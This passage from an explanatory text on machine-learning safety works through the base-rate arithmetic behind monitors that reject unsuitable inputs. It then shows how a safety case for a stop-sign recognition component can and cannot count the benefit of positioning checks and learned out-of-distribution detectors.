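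### False alarms when unsuitable inputs are rare

Even a monitor with a high catch rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 inputs are unsuitable, and that a monitor catches 95% of them and wrongly rejects 5% of the rest:

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Suitable | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms (16%) are correct. Suitable inputs are 99 times as common as unsuitable ones, so the 5% of them that the monitor rejects outnumber the unsuitable inputs it catches. For half of the alarms to be correct, the monitor would have to reject fewer than 1% of suitable inputs while still catching 95% of unsuitable ones.

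A 95% catch rate is also optimistic. Li and colleagues' average for confidence scores implies a rate of roughly 40%, at which only 40 of 535 alarms, or 7%, would be correct. The share of correct alarms is even lower when faults are rarer. At the eye clinic, where one photograph in 100,000 arrives sideways, a monitor with the original rates would reject more than 5,000 good photographs for each sideways one it caught.

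The monitor in the table is still useful because it reduces the unsuitable share of accepted inputs from 1% to 0.05%. Whether this reduction justifies 495 false alarms depends on whether each one leads to a retaken photograph, a patient's trip to another clinic or a needless emergency stop.

### What a safety case can count

To prove that a system is safe, engineers need to know how much a monitor reduces the risk. In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) work through an invented example of a car component that recognises stop signs on public streets in Germany. The component must not miss a stop sign without warning in more than 0.2% of cases. They estimate that 0.05% of uses fall outside the specified conditions, for instance because the driver has crossed into France or the authorities have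 redesigned the signs. Since nobody can test every such situation, they assume that the component fails in all of them.

This assumption uses up a quarter of the permitted failures. A satellite-positioning check can recover some of them. If half of the out-of-scope cases occur because the car has left Germany, and the check detects 99% of these, it catches

50% × 99% = 49.5%

of all out-of-scope cases. The failures the engineers have to allow for such cases fall from 0.05% to about 0.025% of uses. The check does nothing about redesigned signs, and the result is only as good as the 50% estimate. If border crossings caused just 10% of the cases, the check would catch 9.9%.

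Engineers can defend these numbers because they know what the check must detect. Records from existing cars show how often drivers go abroad, and testers can drive a receiver across the border and count its mistakes. No equivalent test exists for a learned detector of unfamiliar inputs. Engineers can measure how often it rejects ordinary German streets and compare it with other detectors on a chosen set of strange images. But no sample represents everything that might appear outside the specified conditions, so they cannot establish in advance what share of unknown inputs the detector will catch, which the false-alarm example put at 95%.

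Engineers can still include a learned monitor's benefit in the calculation for errors inside the domain, where a representative test is possible. In the same example, the model misses about 200 of 100,000 stop signs in testing, and a monitor flags 85 of those misses. From this, Kläs and colleagues conclude with 99.99% confidence that the monitor would flag at least about 30% of such failures in use. They also recommend detectors for unfamiliar inputs as a last line of defence against unforeseen problems, but doubt that engineers should include their benefit in the calculation.
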